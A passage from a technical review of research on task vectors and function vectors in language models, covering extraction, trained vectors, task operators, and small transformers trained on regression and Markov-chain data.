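Li and colleagues describe this kind of timing as "just-in-time", and they distinguish two senses in which a state can represent a task. A task is identifiable from a state if a linear probe can be used to determine which task the prompt contains, and transferable if patching the state into a zero-shot prompt makes the model perform the task. In Gemma 3, they found that a task was identifiable at every "Q:" and "A:" marker but, for the most part, transferable only from the colon just before an answer.

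Neither property appears until the model has read at least one complete example. After that, the task remains identifiable throughout the prompt, but transferability varies by position. It is present at the colon before an answer, largely absent at the markers of the next question, and present again at the next answer. The state at the colon becomes more effective as examples accumulate, presumably because the model gathers the evidence again from the earlier examples each time.

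The model therefore appears to represent the task continuously when tested with probes, but only intermittently when tested with patching.

The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because it depends partly on the experiment. Li and colleagues normally patched each state into the same kind of marker it came from. When they instead moved the state of the colon after "Q" to the colon before the answer, it partly restored the task in some cases. That state therefore contained usable information about the task, even though it had little effect at its original position. The two kinds of representation also evidently overlap, because probes trained on the other markers could identify tasks from the colon before the answer. They did so perfectly except for operations on lists, where they were right about 75 to 80% of the time.

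The two counting tasks that transferred poorly in Gemma 3 are a harder case. For "snake, gold, indigo", the model has to count the colours and answer "two". It became much better at this as the number of examples rose to 32, yet the vector from the 32-example prompt recovered less than half of its accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that counting needs intermediate steps that the model does not condense into one state, or that an inserted vector cannot restart. Overwriting a state halfway through the model might also delete intermediate results, but that can't be the whole problem, because function vectors, which are added to the state instead of replacing it, also worked poorly on these tasks.

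The difficult tasks do not form a natural class across models either. In Qwen3, the tasks that failed to transfer also included English-to-French translation and choosing the first of five words, which need little or no intermediate work. Whether a task fits into one vector seems to depend on how the particular model handles it.

### Longer answers and different surroundings

The same experiments included tasks with several outputs. Some repeated one rule, such as giving the antonyms of three words, and others rearranged a list. In several of these tasks, inserting a vector before the first output was enough to produce all the outputs. When each output followed a different rule, such as an antonym and then a manufacturer ("opponent, iDisk" to "ally, Apple"), the vector usually produced only the first output.

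Li and colleagues looked for the missing rules at the commas between outputs, much as Tikhonov and colleagues had looked at the punctuation in the car task. They took the state of a comma in a prompt with eight examples and patched it into the matching comma of a zero-shot prompt. In six models, the next output was then correct 20 to 46% of the time. When they patched the state of the colon into the same comma instead, it was correct at most 0.4% of the time. So the model does form a usable vector for the second rule, but only when it reaches that comma. Any output after the next one was correct less than 2% of the time, so the vector's effect does not last.

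These accuracies are still lower than when the same rules are tested as separate tasks. Li and colleagues think the full representation may be split between the colon and the commas. A simpler possibility is that the zero-shot prompt provides fewer clues about where one answer ends and the next begins. In either case, anyone steering a model through a multi-stage task should expect to intervene at each stage.

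The vector for a rule also depends on what surrounds the rule. In the largest Gemma 3 model, Li and colleagues plotted vectors for the antonym rule alone, repeated three times in a row, and as the first of several different rules. The vectors formed neighbouring but separate clusters, although they should all lead to the same first answer. The prompts' different vocabulary might explain the separation, or the state might contain some information about the later stages but not enough to carry them out, or both.

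### Negation as a test of systematic generalisation

If a vector represents a general rule, it should work on combinations of words that did not appear in the demonstrations. Philosophers and linguists call this ability systematicity. For example, a person who understands "The cat didn't chase the dog" will also understand "The dog didn't chase the cat". In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto distinguish systematic behaviour, answering correctly on new combinations, from systematic representation, which concerns the structures inside the model that produce the answers. They tested for systematic representation using task vectors and function vectors from GPT-J and Qwen3-4B.

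Yanaka and Yamamoto's easier task was to find the word that expresses negation, such as "not", in a sentence from a review. The harder one was to find the negation's scope, the part of the sentence it affects. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope runs to the end. They asked the models for the scope in several formats: copying out the words, putting brackets around them, giving only the last word, or writing a 1 for each token inside the scope and a 0 for each token outside. Both models failed completely on the last format even with demonstrations, so Yanaka and Yamamoto left it out of the vector experiments.

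The vectors were scored only on sentences that the model had got right with ten demonstrations. At the best layers, vectors for finding the negation word succeeded about 90% of the time in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. Vectors for finding the scope of the negation succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time, depending on the model, the format and the kind of vector.

The success on negation words is less impressive than it looks. A program that always answered "not" would score 64.7% on this task, slightly more than either model scored with demonstrations. If the models mostly answered "not", the sentences they got right would mostly contain that word, and a vector that only made it more likely would do very well. Ruling this out would require scoring the vectors on "no" and "n't" separately.

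The results on scope also need some care because GPT-J did poorly even with demonstrations. It scored 22.6% in the bracket format and 24.5% in the last-word format, while simple shortcuts, such as assuming that the scope always runs to the end of the sentence, would score over 55%. GPT-J had apparently learned little about scope in these formats, so there may have been no adequate representation for a vector to capture. Qwen3-4B's results are more informative because it scored 76.0% when copying out the scope and 69.8% with brackets, but the vectors did not recover most of this performance.

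Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that the models may struggle with the concept of scope or with extracting several tokens. The need to extract several tokens can't explain every failure, since vectors had very little effect in GPT-J even when the answer was only the last word. On scope, replacing the whole hidden state tended to work better than adding a function vector, so at least some of the failure comes from the choice of vector or how it was applied. The study gives no good reason to think that these vectors support systematic generalisation, but its negative results do not show that the models lack a representation that would.

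### Searching more of the model

Li and colleagues found direct evidence that an extraction method can miss a task. They could not get function vectors to work at all in zero-shot prompts for Gemma 3, although patching whole hidden states worked on most simple tasks in the same models. They suspect the added vectors were too weak compared with Gemma's large hidden states. If they had tested only function vectors, they might have concluded that Gemma 3 forms no transferable representation of even the easiest tasks.

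Xiong and colleagues instead tried to capture everything the demonstrations do to the attention heads. For each head, they measured the rescaling w and the addition b from their equation u = w·u′ + b on a set of queries with demonstrations. They then applied the averages of w and b in zero-shot prompts, at every layer and at positions throughout the query and the answer. They call the result a task operator. Like a task vector, it is fixed in advance, but its effect depends on the input because w multiplies what the head computes for the new query.

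In four Llama and Qwen models, the operator usually recovered more of the benefit of demonstrations than task vectors or function vectors did. The exceptions were mainly cases where demonstrations barely helped. The eight tasks included school mathematics and graduate-level science questions, on which the models wrote out their reasoning. So even where a single vector fails, part of what a model gains from demonstrations can be separated from the particular query and reused. This counts against the idea that the model simply compares each new query with the examples from scratch.

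The operator is not a single task vector, though. In Llama-3.1-8B, it contains about 130,000 numbers for each position, compared with 4,096 in one hidden state. Xiong and colleagues found that it was important to include the query words and answer tokens. When they removed parts of the operator one at a time, they found that a few layers and positions mattered most, but these differed from task to task. A method that always uses the same token and layer will miss many of them.

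A better search may still find single vectors for some of these tasks, since trained vectors sometimes work where extracted ones fail. For other tasks it cannot, because one vector cannot encode certain mappings, as Dong and colleagues argue in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026).

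## Vectors found by training instead of extraction

When an extracted vector fails, the cause may be a poor choice of token, layer or attention heads. Training a vector makes these choices matter much less. The experimenter freezes the model's weights, adds a vector θ to a hidden state in prompts that contain only a query, and adjusts θ by gradient descent until the model gives the right answers. For N queries xᵢ with correct answers yᵢ, the aim is to minimise

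loss(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, h + θ)

where h is the hidden state at the chosen token and layer. Examples that could have served as demonstrations are now training data, and the model never sees several of them together in a prompt. In-context learning therefore plays no part in producing θ.

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, call the result a learned task vector. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and seven tasks: capitals, antonyms, giving the capitalised first letter of a word, and four kinds of text classification. Adding the vectors to the last token at layer 16 of 32 gave an average accuracy of 83.5%. At the same token and layer, vectors extracted from whole hidden states reached 37.8% and function vectors 37.3%. Eight demonstrations in the prompt gave slightly under 80%.

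Learned vectors also worked in settings where extracted ones do badly. They worked when added to the fourth token of the prompt instead of the last, and they improved accuracy further when the prompt already contained demonstrations. They were less accurate in late layers than in early ones, but still useful. Adding many vectors at once, at five tokens and every fourth layer, did not help on the three simplest tasks, probably because so many trainable parameters overfit the training examples.

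Training a vector is in effect a very small kind of fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues compared it with LoRA, a standard method that fine-tunes a model through small changes to its weights, on classifying the sentiment of film reviews. One vector of 4,096 numbers, added at the start of the model, scored 92.9%. LoRA scored 91.6% with twice as many trainable numbers.

### How a learned vector changes the answer

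An attention head multiplies each state it reads by a fixed matrix M, so adding θ to a state adds some multiple of Mθ to the head's output. Yang and colleagues summed Mθ over all the heads after the injection point, rescaled the sum to the length of θ, and injected it instead of θ. This restored much of the gain in accuracy, which suggests that θ acts largely through the heads. Disabling the most important 10% of heads did far more damage than disabling a random 10%, and many of these important heads were just after the injection layer or near the end of the model.

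The overall effect of θ turned out to be surprisingly simple. For the sentiment task, they fitted a matrix W for each injection layer so that

θW ≈ (final state with θ) − (final state without θ)

Any such matrix W can be split into a rotation Q and a stretch Σ, with W = QΣ. The rotation matters most for vectors injected early. The logit lens decodes these vectors into irrelevant words, but once Q has rotated them, it decodes them into words related to the task. Vectors injected late already point towards the task's output words, so Q hardly rotates them and the later layers mainly change their size.

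To test the fit, Yang and colleagues used W to build a substitute vector that should raise the scores of both possible answers, "positive" and "negative". It worked as well as the learned vector at most layers, which is good evidence for the linear description. The substitute was not designed to favour either answer, so the choice between them must come mostly from how the model processes the review. This suggests that the learned vector has a fairly modest role on this task, which may mainly be to make the model answer with one of those two words.

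Learned vectors for different tasks mostly pointed in different directions. The exception was a moderate similarity between the vectors for two datasets whose answers are "true" and "false". Yang and colleagues attribute this similarity to the shared labels, but both datasets also ask whether one sentence follows from another, so it could equally come from the task.

### Learning how much each head contributes

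Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, kept more of the original method. They started from average head outputs ā on prompts with demonstrations, as for a function vector, and trained only the weight given to each head. For layer ℓ, their learnable task vector is

v(ℓ) = Σ ω(ℓ,j) ā(ℓ,j), summed over the heads j in that layer

They added one such vector at every layer. A function vector for GPT-J gives ten heads a weight of one and the rest zero, while this method learns all 448 weights. The training objective was again the log probability of the right answer, but on prompts with shuffled demonstrations. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy in per cent on six of the 15 tasks. The shuffled prompts had five demonstrations each.

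| Task | Query alone | With function vector | With learned weights | Shuffled prompt | With function vector | With learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 2.3 | 35.2 | 53.5 | 37.5 | 64.5 | 65.6 |
| English to French | 0.0 | 23.4 | 53.5 | 52.0 | 71.9 | 75.4 |
| Product to company | 0.0 | 29.3 | 66.4 | 57.4 | 62.5 | 74.2 |
| Synonyms | 1.2 | 2.7 | 18.8 | 6.2 | 10.5 | 40.6 |
| Sentiment | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.9 | 74.6 | 69.5 | 94.5 |
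| Finding a place name in a text | 6.6 | 37.9 | 27.3 | 23.4 | 43.4 | 57.4 |

The learned weights gave the best result in 29 of the 30 comparisons with four other methods, although the lead was often within the margin of error. The sentiment vector worked very well on shuffled prompts and poorly on the query alone, presumably because it was trained on prompts that already showed the possible answers. The method also needs a lot of training, with 10,000 examples and about 120,000 steps per task.

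Saglam and colleagues describe the weights as an approximation to those the model uses to represent a task, which is hard to accept because the residual stream ordinarily adds every head's output with a weight of one. A learned weight of two or minus one therefore describes an intervention, not something the model does. They also found no meaningful pattern in the weights, which all lay between −3 and 3. Nearly all of the random values they started training from, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, would already fall in that range. Quite different weights might work just as well.

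### Matching the model's own predictions

Because accuracy is a coarse measure, a vector could score well and still make the model far more confident than the demonstrations do, or cause different mistakes. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* therefore proposes comparing the full set of predicted probabilities:

discrepancy = average over queries x of KL( p(answer | demonstrations, x) ‖ p(answer | vector, x) )

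KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The measure needs no correct answers for the test queries. Across four extraction methods, four datasets and two models, lower discrepancy correlated with higher accuracy, and most correlations were above 0.6 in magnitude.

The same paper introduces a method called the linear task vector, which is different from the learned task vector. It takes the last token's final hidden state h for a query alone and predicts how demonstrations would change it:

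v(x) = W h(x)

Here W is a matrix fitted by regression to 256 unlabelled queries, using states from prompts with and without demonstrations. The abstract reports an average improvement of 9.2% over eight classification datasets and five models, but this is the figure for LLaMA-2-13B alone, where the linear task vector reached 79.5% accuracy and the best rival method 70.2%. The gain was 2.9 to 7.9 percentage points in the other four models and averaged about 5.7 over all five. One rival method normally tunes its settings on labelled data, and when allowed to do so, it outperformed the linear task vector on both LLaMA-2 models.

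Despite its name, the method uses a matrix with millions of entries to produce a new vector for every query, rather than one vector for the whole task. When the experimenters used a single constant vector instead, Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.7%, below the 63.5% it reached with no vector. They conclude that the vector has to depend on the query. This is true in the final layer, where a constant vector changes each label's score by the same amount for every query. When a fixed vector is added in the middle layers, the rest of the model can still combine it with the query, as in the experiments of Yang and colleagues.

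Matching predictions is a stricter test than accuracy, but it still compares only outputs, not the computations behind them.

### Two vectors before the first layer

Trained vectors can work even when they are added only to the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. In *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026) added a "readout" vector to the embeddings of the last token and the few tokens that introduce the answer, and a "context" vector to those of nearly all the other tokens. They trained both vectors so that the model would give the right answers on prompts with and without demonstrations.

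They tested the method on the 18 tasks from Hendel and colleagues, using five of the same models (Pythia in three sizes, GPT-J and LLaMA 7B) and at most 256 training queries per task. Mean accuracy was 12.5% with the query alone, 75.8% with extracted task vectors, 90.8% with 15 demonstrations and 91.5% with the two trained vectors.

One vector shared by all these tokens did roughly 28 to 44 percentage points worse, depending on the task and model. Ding and colleagues explain this with the gradients of the loss, which show how each group of tokens would have to change to improve the answers. The directions for the two groups were nearly at right angles, so one shared vector cannot match both. The comparison did not include a single vector at the last token in a middle layer, so it does not show that a task needs two vectors in general.

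The two vectors seem to have different effects. When Idefics2 answered questions about images, the first word of the correct answer often already ranked first among the task's possible answers, yet the model almost never produced it. The readout vector alone made the model answer in the expected form, while the context vector alone improved the ranking but rarely changed the output. Ding and colleagues conclude that the vectors mainly bring out answers already present in the model.

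### Corrections that depend on the input

The task operators of Xiong and colleagues also go beyond a single extracted vector, but without any training. Because they rescale each head's output (w) as well as adding to it (b), the correction varies with the input. This helps most on tasks such as reversing a sequence or removing duplicates from it (accuracy in per cent, rounded):

| Model and task | Eight demonstrations | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator |
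|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reversing | 67 | 9 | 21 | 60 |
| Qwen3-8B, removing duplicates | 77 | 9 | 57 | 66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reversing | 48 | 6 | 6 | 52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, removing duplicates | 38 | 2 | 2 | 28 |

In Qwen3-4B, Xiong and colleagues also tested w and b separately at the fixed tokens of the prompt template. Together, they scored 67% on translation, but either one alone scored zero on translation and on the four other tasks with short answers. An ordinary task vector, which is also fixed, scored 44% on translation and 92% on converting words to upper case in the same model, so the failure is specific to applying a constant shift to every head at those tokens.

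Unlike a learned vector, an operator is derived entirely from how the model processed demonstrations, and it seems to share the limits of those demonstrations. On graduate-level science questions, demonstrations helped the two Llama models very little or made them slightly worse, and the operator didn't improve their results either.

### What a trained vector proves

If a trained vector works on new queries, the model can do the task without demonstrations, and a change at one point is enough to make it do so. This does not prove that the model builds the same vector when it reads examples. A failure of training is more informative than a failure of extraction, because training searches for any vector that works, while extraction tests only the one the model produced. However, the search can fail even when a working vector exists.

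Some trained vectors clearly don't match what in-context learning produces. Ding and colleagues added their vectors to the input embeddings. An arrow's input embedding is the same whatever examples come before it, so in-context learning cannot have put any task information there. The learned vectors of Yang and colleagues were more accurate than eight demonstrations, so they can't simply be copies of what those demonstrations produce. In the transfer experiments on linear task vectors, a mapping taken from Qwen-2.5-72B and adapted to the 7-billion-parameter version let the smaller model separate subjective from objective sentences with 90% accuracy, compared with 76% for its own in-context learning.

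Training can also find many different solutions. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a set of vectors, one at each of several layers, to reproduce a model's gains from reinforcement learning. They then trained a second set at right angles to the first, a third at right angles to both, and so on. On science questions in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the first set reached 67.5% and the eighth still reached 62.0%. A vector that works may therefore be weak evidence of the direction a model normally uses, although this experiment did not involve in-context learning.

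Connecting a trained vector to in-context learning requires an experiment on prompts that contain demonstrations. One could first check whether the demonstrations move the hidden state along θ, at the layer and token where θ was trained, and whether they move it further as more examples make the model more accurate. The next step would be to remove that movement while leaving the demonstrations in place:

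h′ = h − (c − c₀) θ/‖θ‖, with c = h·θ/‖θ‖

Here c is the amount of θ's direction in the state, and c₀ is its average in prompts for other tasks. If accuracy falls on this task but not on others, and removing an equally large component in a control direction does not cause a similar drop, the model relies on something that the trained vector captures. A trained vector may be much larger than anything the demonstrations produce, so a second test would set c to its usual value for the task in a prompt without demonstrations, to see whether that amount is enough for the model to perform the task.

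A negative result would be harder to interpret. The model might use another direction that training could have found, so it would be better to train several vectors at right angles to each other and remove all their directions together, again with a control of the same size. The model might also have a backup mechanism that takes over when those directions are removed.

Similar hidden states later in the model are weaker evidence. Yang and colleagues found that learned vectors moved later hidden states closer to those from prompts with demonstrations, measured by how well the states aligned with the possible labels and separated the right label from the wrong one. Saglam and colleagues found a similar match in the final hidden states of small models trained on regression. But two methods that produce the same answers must become alike in these respects by the last layer, even if they start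 from unrelated vectors.

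## Small transformers trained from scratch

Training a vector shows what representations a model can use, but not which ones it forms from examples in a prompt. These are hard to identify in a large language model because nobody knows exactly which tasks its training text contained or what an ideal learner would conclude from a given prompt. Some researchers therefore train small transformers on artificial data. Because they choose the tasks, they can compare a model's hidden states with the true task at any stage of training, and they can often calculate the best possible prediction.

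### How tasks become separate

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters on regression problems of the form y = w·x + noise. Each input x has 16 numbers. The 16 weights in w are divided into four groups of four, and only one group is non-zero in each prompt. That group is the hidden task, and the values of its four weights are new in every prompt.

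With this design, the model's errors indicate which method it uses. A model that recognises the group has only four unknowns, so its error should approach zero after about four examples. Otherwise it has to consider all 16 weights and may need up to 16 examples.

In the run that Han and colleagues analyse most closely, the error fell in stages. At first the middle-layer states for all the groups were close together, and the model's errors resembled those of a general method for 16 weights. Then the states for one group moved away from the rest, and the model began to treat that group's problems as having four unknowns. Later the states for the other three groups separated too, and the model reached the best possible method for all four groups.

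To test whether these clusters affect the model's method, Han and colleagues replaced the layer-5 states in a prompt from one group with the average state of another. When three groups still shared a cluster, swaps among them had no effect or slightly reduced the error, but swaps between the two clusters raised it sharply. By the end of training, any other group's average state raised the error, and the average state of the prompt's own group lowered it. At both stages, the model seemed to have one method for each cluster.

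The timing does not show whether better separation made specialised methods worth learning or early specialised methods pushed the states apart. The stages also vary between runs. In two of three repeats, one group developed differently from the others, and in the third all four groups improved together.

A model may never separate tasks that share structure. Another experiment used eight groups of weights, four overlapping within one half of the input and four within the other. The model soon separated the two halves, but never the groups within each. For mixtures of different kinds of regression, the main text reports overlapping states, but an appendix contradicts this and reports distinct clusters.

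### A score for separability

Han and colleagues defined a measure called task decodability to study separation in language models. They take 100 prompts for each task and save the hidden state of the token just before the answer. For each state, they find the ten nearest states from other prompts and guess the task that most of them belong to.

task decodability = (number of states with a correct guess) / (number of states)

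They report the layer with the highest score. Their 12 tasks come in two sets. In the first, the model must give the first noun, verb, adjective, adverb, preposition or pronoun in a sentence. In the second, it applies one of six logical operations, such as AND or XOR, to two five-digit binary numbers. The inputs within each set look alike, so the query's vocabulary cannot reveal the task. Each set also has a null task with random answers.

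Tasks with higher decodability generally had higher accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, three Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, and Mamba 8B, a language model that is not a transformer. Han and colleagues also examined checkpoints of OLMo-7B saved at different stages of its training. Decodability and accuracy rose together gradually, without the sudden changes seen in the small model.

Well-separated tasks also responded more to patching in Llama-3.1-8B. For tasks such as AND and finding a noun, inserting the task's average state improved performance by up to 14%, and inserting the null task's average reduced it by up to 15%. For XOR, adjectives and other tasks whose states overlapped with the null task, the corresponding changes were only about 2% and 6%.

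Han and colleagues suggest that AND and OR are easier to encode because they are more common in language. A simpler possible explanation is that the state encodes only how common 1s are in the answers, which would reproduce much of this pattern. With random inputs, AND gives a 1 a quarter of the time and OR three quarters of the time, while XOR and its opposite XNOR give a 1 half the time, as random answers do. The score also depends on the other tasks in the set, since almost any task looks separable when the others are very different from it.

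Changing the model is a more direct test than comparing tasks. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B with four examples per prompt, averaged over the tasks in each set.

| Change | Parts of speech: decodability | Parts of speech: accuracy | Binary: decodability | Binary: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| Fine-tuning the first ten layers | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
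| Fine-tuning the last ten layers | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Prompting, no fine-tuning | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

Fine-tuning the early layers helped most, which fits the idea that they identify the task. But fine-tuning them changes much besides separability, so the result does not prove that separability caused the improvement. Fine-tuning the last ten layers raised accuracy on the binary tasks by 40 percentage points, but it could not change decodability because those layers come after the one where decodability was measured. Prompting made the part-of-speech tasks almost perfectly decodable, yet accuracy stayed at about a third, so a model can evidently identify a task and still do it badly.

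### When no single vector forms

Hidden states that separate by task may still not work when patched into another prompt. Yang, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) by applying Hendel and colleagues' patching procedure to models they had trained from scratch. Their main model had three layers and learned linear regression with six weights that changed with every prompt. With a patched vector, its mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing. The error was lower still with full demonstrations.

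The task vector formed only when the prompt began with a special placeholder token and then alternated inputs and outputs with nothing between them. The researchers found no sign of a task vector when a separator, like the arrow in "Apple → Red", stood between each input and its output. They suggest that a pretrained language model has already learned a meaning for the arrow and uses it to gather information about the task, while the arrow is only filler for a model trained from scratch.

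Patching worked best in models with three to five layers and on problems with few weights. In an eight-layer model, patching did hardly better than guessing, although the model still learned well from demonstrations. In some models, the vector worked best after about four examples and lost its effect as more were added, even though the error with the full prompt stayed low.

Yang, Lin and colleagues conclude that deeper models spread the task information over several layers. A failed patch at each layer shows that a transformer can learn well in context without forming a vector that this method can find, but it does not show where the task information is. Depth alone cannot prevent such vectors from forming, since Hendel and colleagues found them in a model with 60 layers.

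### Training a model to put the task in one place

The same researchers then changed the training so that a vector would form at a layer of their choice. For every number of examples i in a prompt, they added a second term to the usual loss:

loss = Σᵢ [ error on xᵢ₊₁, given the first i examples + error on x′, given only hᵢ ]

Here hᵢ is the hidden state at the chosen layer after i examples, and x′ is a separate query given to the model without examples. The first term is the ordinary training loss for in-context learning. The second increases the loss unless hᵢ contains everything the model needs to answer x′.

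In eight-layer models, this worked as long as the chosen layer was in the middle or later. Patching in the vector then worked about as well as giving the demonstrations, and ordinary in-context learning was no worse than before. So the architecture did not prevent the normally trained models from forming a usable vector.

Models trained this way were also sometimes more robust. In a task where each output is (a·x + b) mod 1000 for some a and b, they adapted much better than normally trained models when the rule changed partway through the prompt. They also handled incorrect labels better in sequences from hidden Markov models and finite automata, two kinds of artificial language. Their advantage was slight on linear regression.

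Some of the improvement may come from extra training. The added term gives the model another query to answer at every step, and with the hidden Markov models, these queries were short sequences that resembled the test prompts more than the long training documents did. A fairer comparison would give the normally trained model the same extra sequences with their examples in the prompt.

### Patching with exact predictions

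Sequence tasks allow a more detailed check than regression because researchers can compare the model's probability for each possible next symbol with the correct probability. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy trained two-layer transformers on sequences generated by Markov chains over a set of ten symbols. In a Markov chain, the probabilities of the next symbol depend only on the current symbol, so a ten-by-ten table T describes the chain. Each chain is a task, and the number of chains in the training set, K, measures how varied the tasks are.

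A model could predict these sequences by recalling the chains it saw in training. The ideal version of this strategy works out how probable each chain k is, given the sequence so far, and averages their predictions:

p(b follows a) = Σₖ p(chain k | sequence) · Tₖ(b | a)

Alternatively, it could ignore the training chains and infer the probabilities from the sequence itself:

p(b follows a) = (n(a,b) + 1) / (n(a) + 10)

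where n(a,b) is the number of times b has followed a, and n(a) is the number of times any symbol has followed a. Suppose ten symbols have followed 3 so far, and four of them were 7. Inference gives 7 a probability of 5/20, or 0.25, after the next 3. A model that recognised the chain could give the true value, perhaps 0.37, from its training. Recall needs a shorter sequence to predict well, but it only works for chains the model knows.

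Gibson and colleagues traced how the recalling models work. The first attention layer brings information about each symbol to the position after it, and the first MLP turns each neighbouring pair into a vector λ. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence:

φ = (1/n) Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

The second MLP then combines φ with the current symbol to produce the prediction. The average φ is the task vector. The first MLP is essential because if λ were just the sum of a code for each symbol, the average would record how often each symbol occurred, but not which symbols followed which. Hendel and colleagues had not explained how a model forms its task vector or turns it into an answer. This circuit explains both, though in a far simpler model than theirs.

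For the patching test, they used a model trained on 128 chains. They saved φ while the model processed a sequence from one chain, then inserted it during a sequence from another. If φ carries the task, the output should match a hybrid predictor that identifies the chain from the first sequence but takes the current symbol from the second. The output did resemble this predictor's, even though the second sequence contained plenty of evidence for its own chain. Hendel and colleagues proposed this same division between the task and the current input. The comparison covers the probabilities of all ten symbols, so it is stronger evidence than a rise in accuracy.

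The vector might hold either the counts of symbol pairs or an estimate of which chain produced them. Linear decoders trained on φ identified the chain well when K was small enough for the model's width, but they never recovered the counts that accurately. The task vector in these models therefore seems to represent the probabilities of the known chains.

### Steering between the corners of a simplex

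Yan and colleagues tested whether the weights in their equation for mixed tasks match the probabilities that the Bayesian account predicts. In their simplest experiment, each task is a loaded die and the model predicts the next roll. In an invented example, three dice roll a six with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. If each die is equally likely at first to be the one being rolled, their probabilities after two sixes are proportional to 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01, or about 0.83, 0.13 and 0.03. The probability of another six is then 0.83 × 0.5 + 0.13 × 0.2 + 0.03 × 0.1, or about 0.45.

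Yan and colleagues defined the task vector θₖ as the average late-sequence hidden state for task k minus the average over all tasks. Three task vectors form the corners of a triangle, and every weighted average of them lies inside it. (A simplex generalizes this shape to any number of corners.) In the dice example, the hidden state should lie near the first die's corner, with weights of 0.83, 0.13 and 0.03. They could calculate the exact probabilities for dice, Markov chains and linear regression, and the weights in the middle layers followed them closely in all three.

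This could be a by-product of the computation, so they also intervened on the hidden state. They chose a random set of weights, moved the hidden state to the corresponding point in the triangle while leaving the rest of it unchanged, and compared the output with the prediction implied by those weights. The average KL divergence from this prediction fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. In regression, the typical error fell from 2.8 to 1.1.

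Several controls on the Markov chain model show what the steering depends on:

| Point used for steering | KL divergence from the intended mixture |
|---|---|
| No steering | 0.23 |
| The intended mixture | 0.06 |
| The corner of the most likely task | 0.09 |
| The mixture with two corners swapped | 0.14 |
| The mixture with all three corners reassigned | 0.20 |
| A mixture of random vectors of the same length | 0.22 |

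The model therefore responds to the particular corners, not just to any movement in the same plane. However, steering to the single most likely task (third row) achieves more than four fifths of the improvement, so representing the exact mixture adds a fairly small further improvement on average.

### Recalling a known task and inferring a new one

Two numbers specify any point in a triangle with three known dice at its corners, but a six-sided die has five probabilities that can vary freely. A model that has to predict rolls of an unfamiliar die accurately must therefore keep some information outside the plane of the triangle.

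Yan and colleagues trained small transformers, taking 90% of the training sequences from three common tasks and the rest from up to 1,024 rare ones. The models treated new sequences as mixtures of known tasks when there were few rare tasks, but learned to predict from each sequence's own statistics when there were many. In the second case, the hidden states for new tasks also became nearly perpendicular to the plane of the common task vectors. That alone is weak evidence, because most random directions in a 128-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to a given plane.

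Ablation gave much better evidence. Yan and colleagues removed either the directions of the common task vectors or a separate set of directions they had found by optimisation. The table shows how much of the benefit of context the models lost in each case. At a loss of 100%, context no longer helps, and above that it makes predictions worse.

| Data | Task-vector directions removed: common tasks | Task-vector directions removed: new tasks | Other directions removed: common tasks | Other directions removed: new tasks |
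|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Each ablation damaged one ability and left the other largely intact. Removing random directions reduced performance on new tasks by only 2 to 3%. The optimised ablation subtracted more than the full component along its directions, so it was a stronger intervention than removing them.

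Gibson and colleagues also found separate mechanisms. Their models inferred new chains with an induction head that averages over all earlier matches, without building a task vector. Models trained on fewer than about 94 chains learned to recall them and never developed this head. Models trained on more chains first learned to infer, but with up to an estimated 7,000 chains, they would switch to recall if trained for long enough. Above that number, they would keep inferring, apparently because they cannot store and retrieve so many chains. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation, and a second method put it at about 5,000.

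The lower threshold depends on which mechanism develops first. It roughly doubled when Gibson and colleagues slowed the development of the induction head, and rose tenfold when they sped up memorisation by giving the model the identity of the chain. Yan and colleagues found that, over the range they could test, the shift towards inference disappeared if each rare task kept the same amount of training data. A varied training set seems to favour inference partly because the model sees each task too rarely to memorise it quickly.

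Task vectors can encode new tasks as well as help a model recall tasks from training. Gibson and colleagues built a simplified model that could pass information about the sequence only through φ. When φ had at least about 100 numbers, enough to hold the whole table, and there were very many training chains, the model predicted new chains almost as well as possible. In Yang, Lin and colleagues' experiments, every prompt used new regression weights, and a patched vector still carried much of the information about them.

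### What has been checked in language models

The most direct counterpart to the triangle in a large model is in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Yan and colleagues prompted the model with up to 128 statements by one of three personas and measured how close its hidden state was to each persona's vector. The weight on the correct persona rose from 1/3 to 0.95. A learner gathering evidence would show a similar rise, but nobody can calculate the exact probabilities for such a prompt, so the test is much looser than the one with dice.

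Yan and colleagues also compared 12 word tasks, such as antonyms, with versions that applied an unnatural change to the input or the answer. In 12 language models, the states for the altered tasks were nearly perpendicular to the vectors of the familiar ones. This result needs the same caution as in the small models, because the language models have thousands of dimensions. Yan and colleagues ran no ablations to support it and did not try steering in the language models. In the closest experiment, Xiong, Cai and colleagues patched mixtures of two task vectors into Llama-3 8B and found that the output followed the mixture only roughly.

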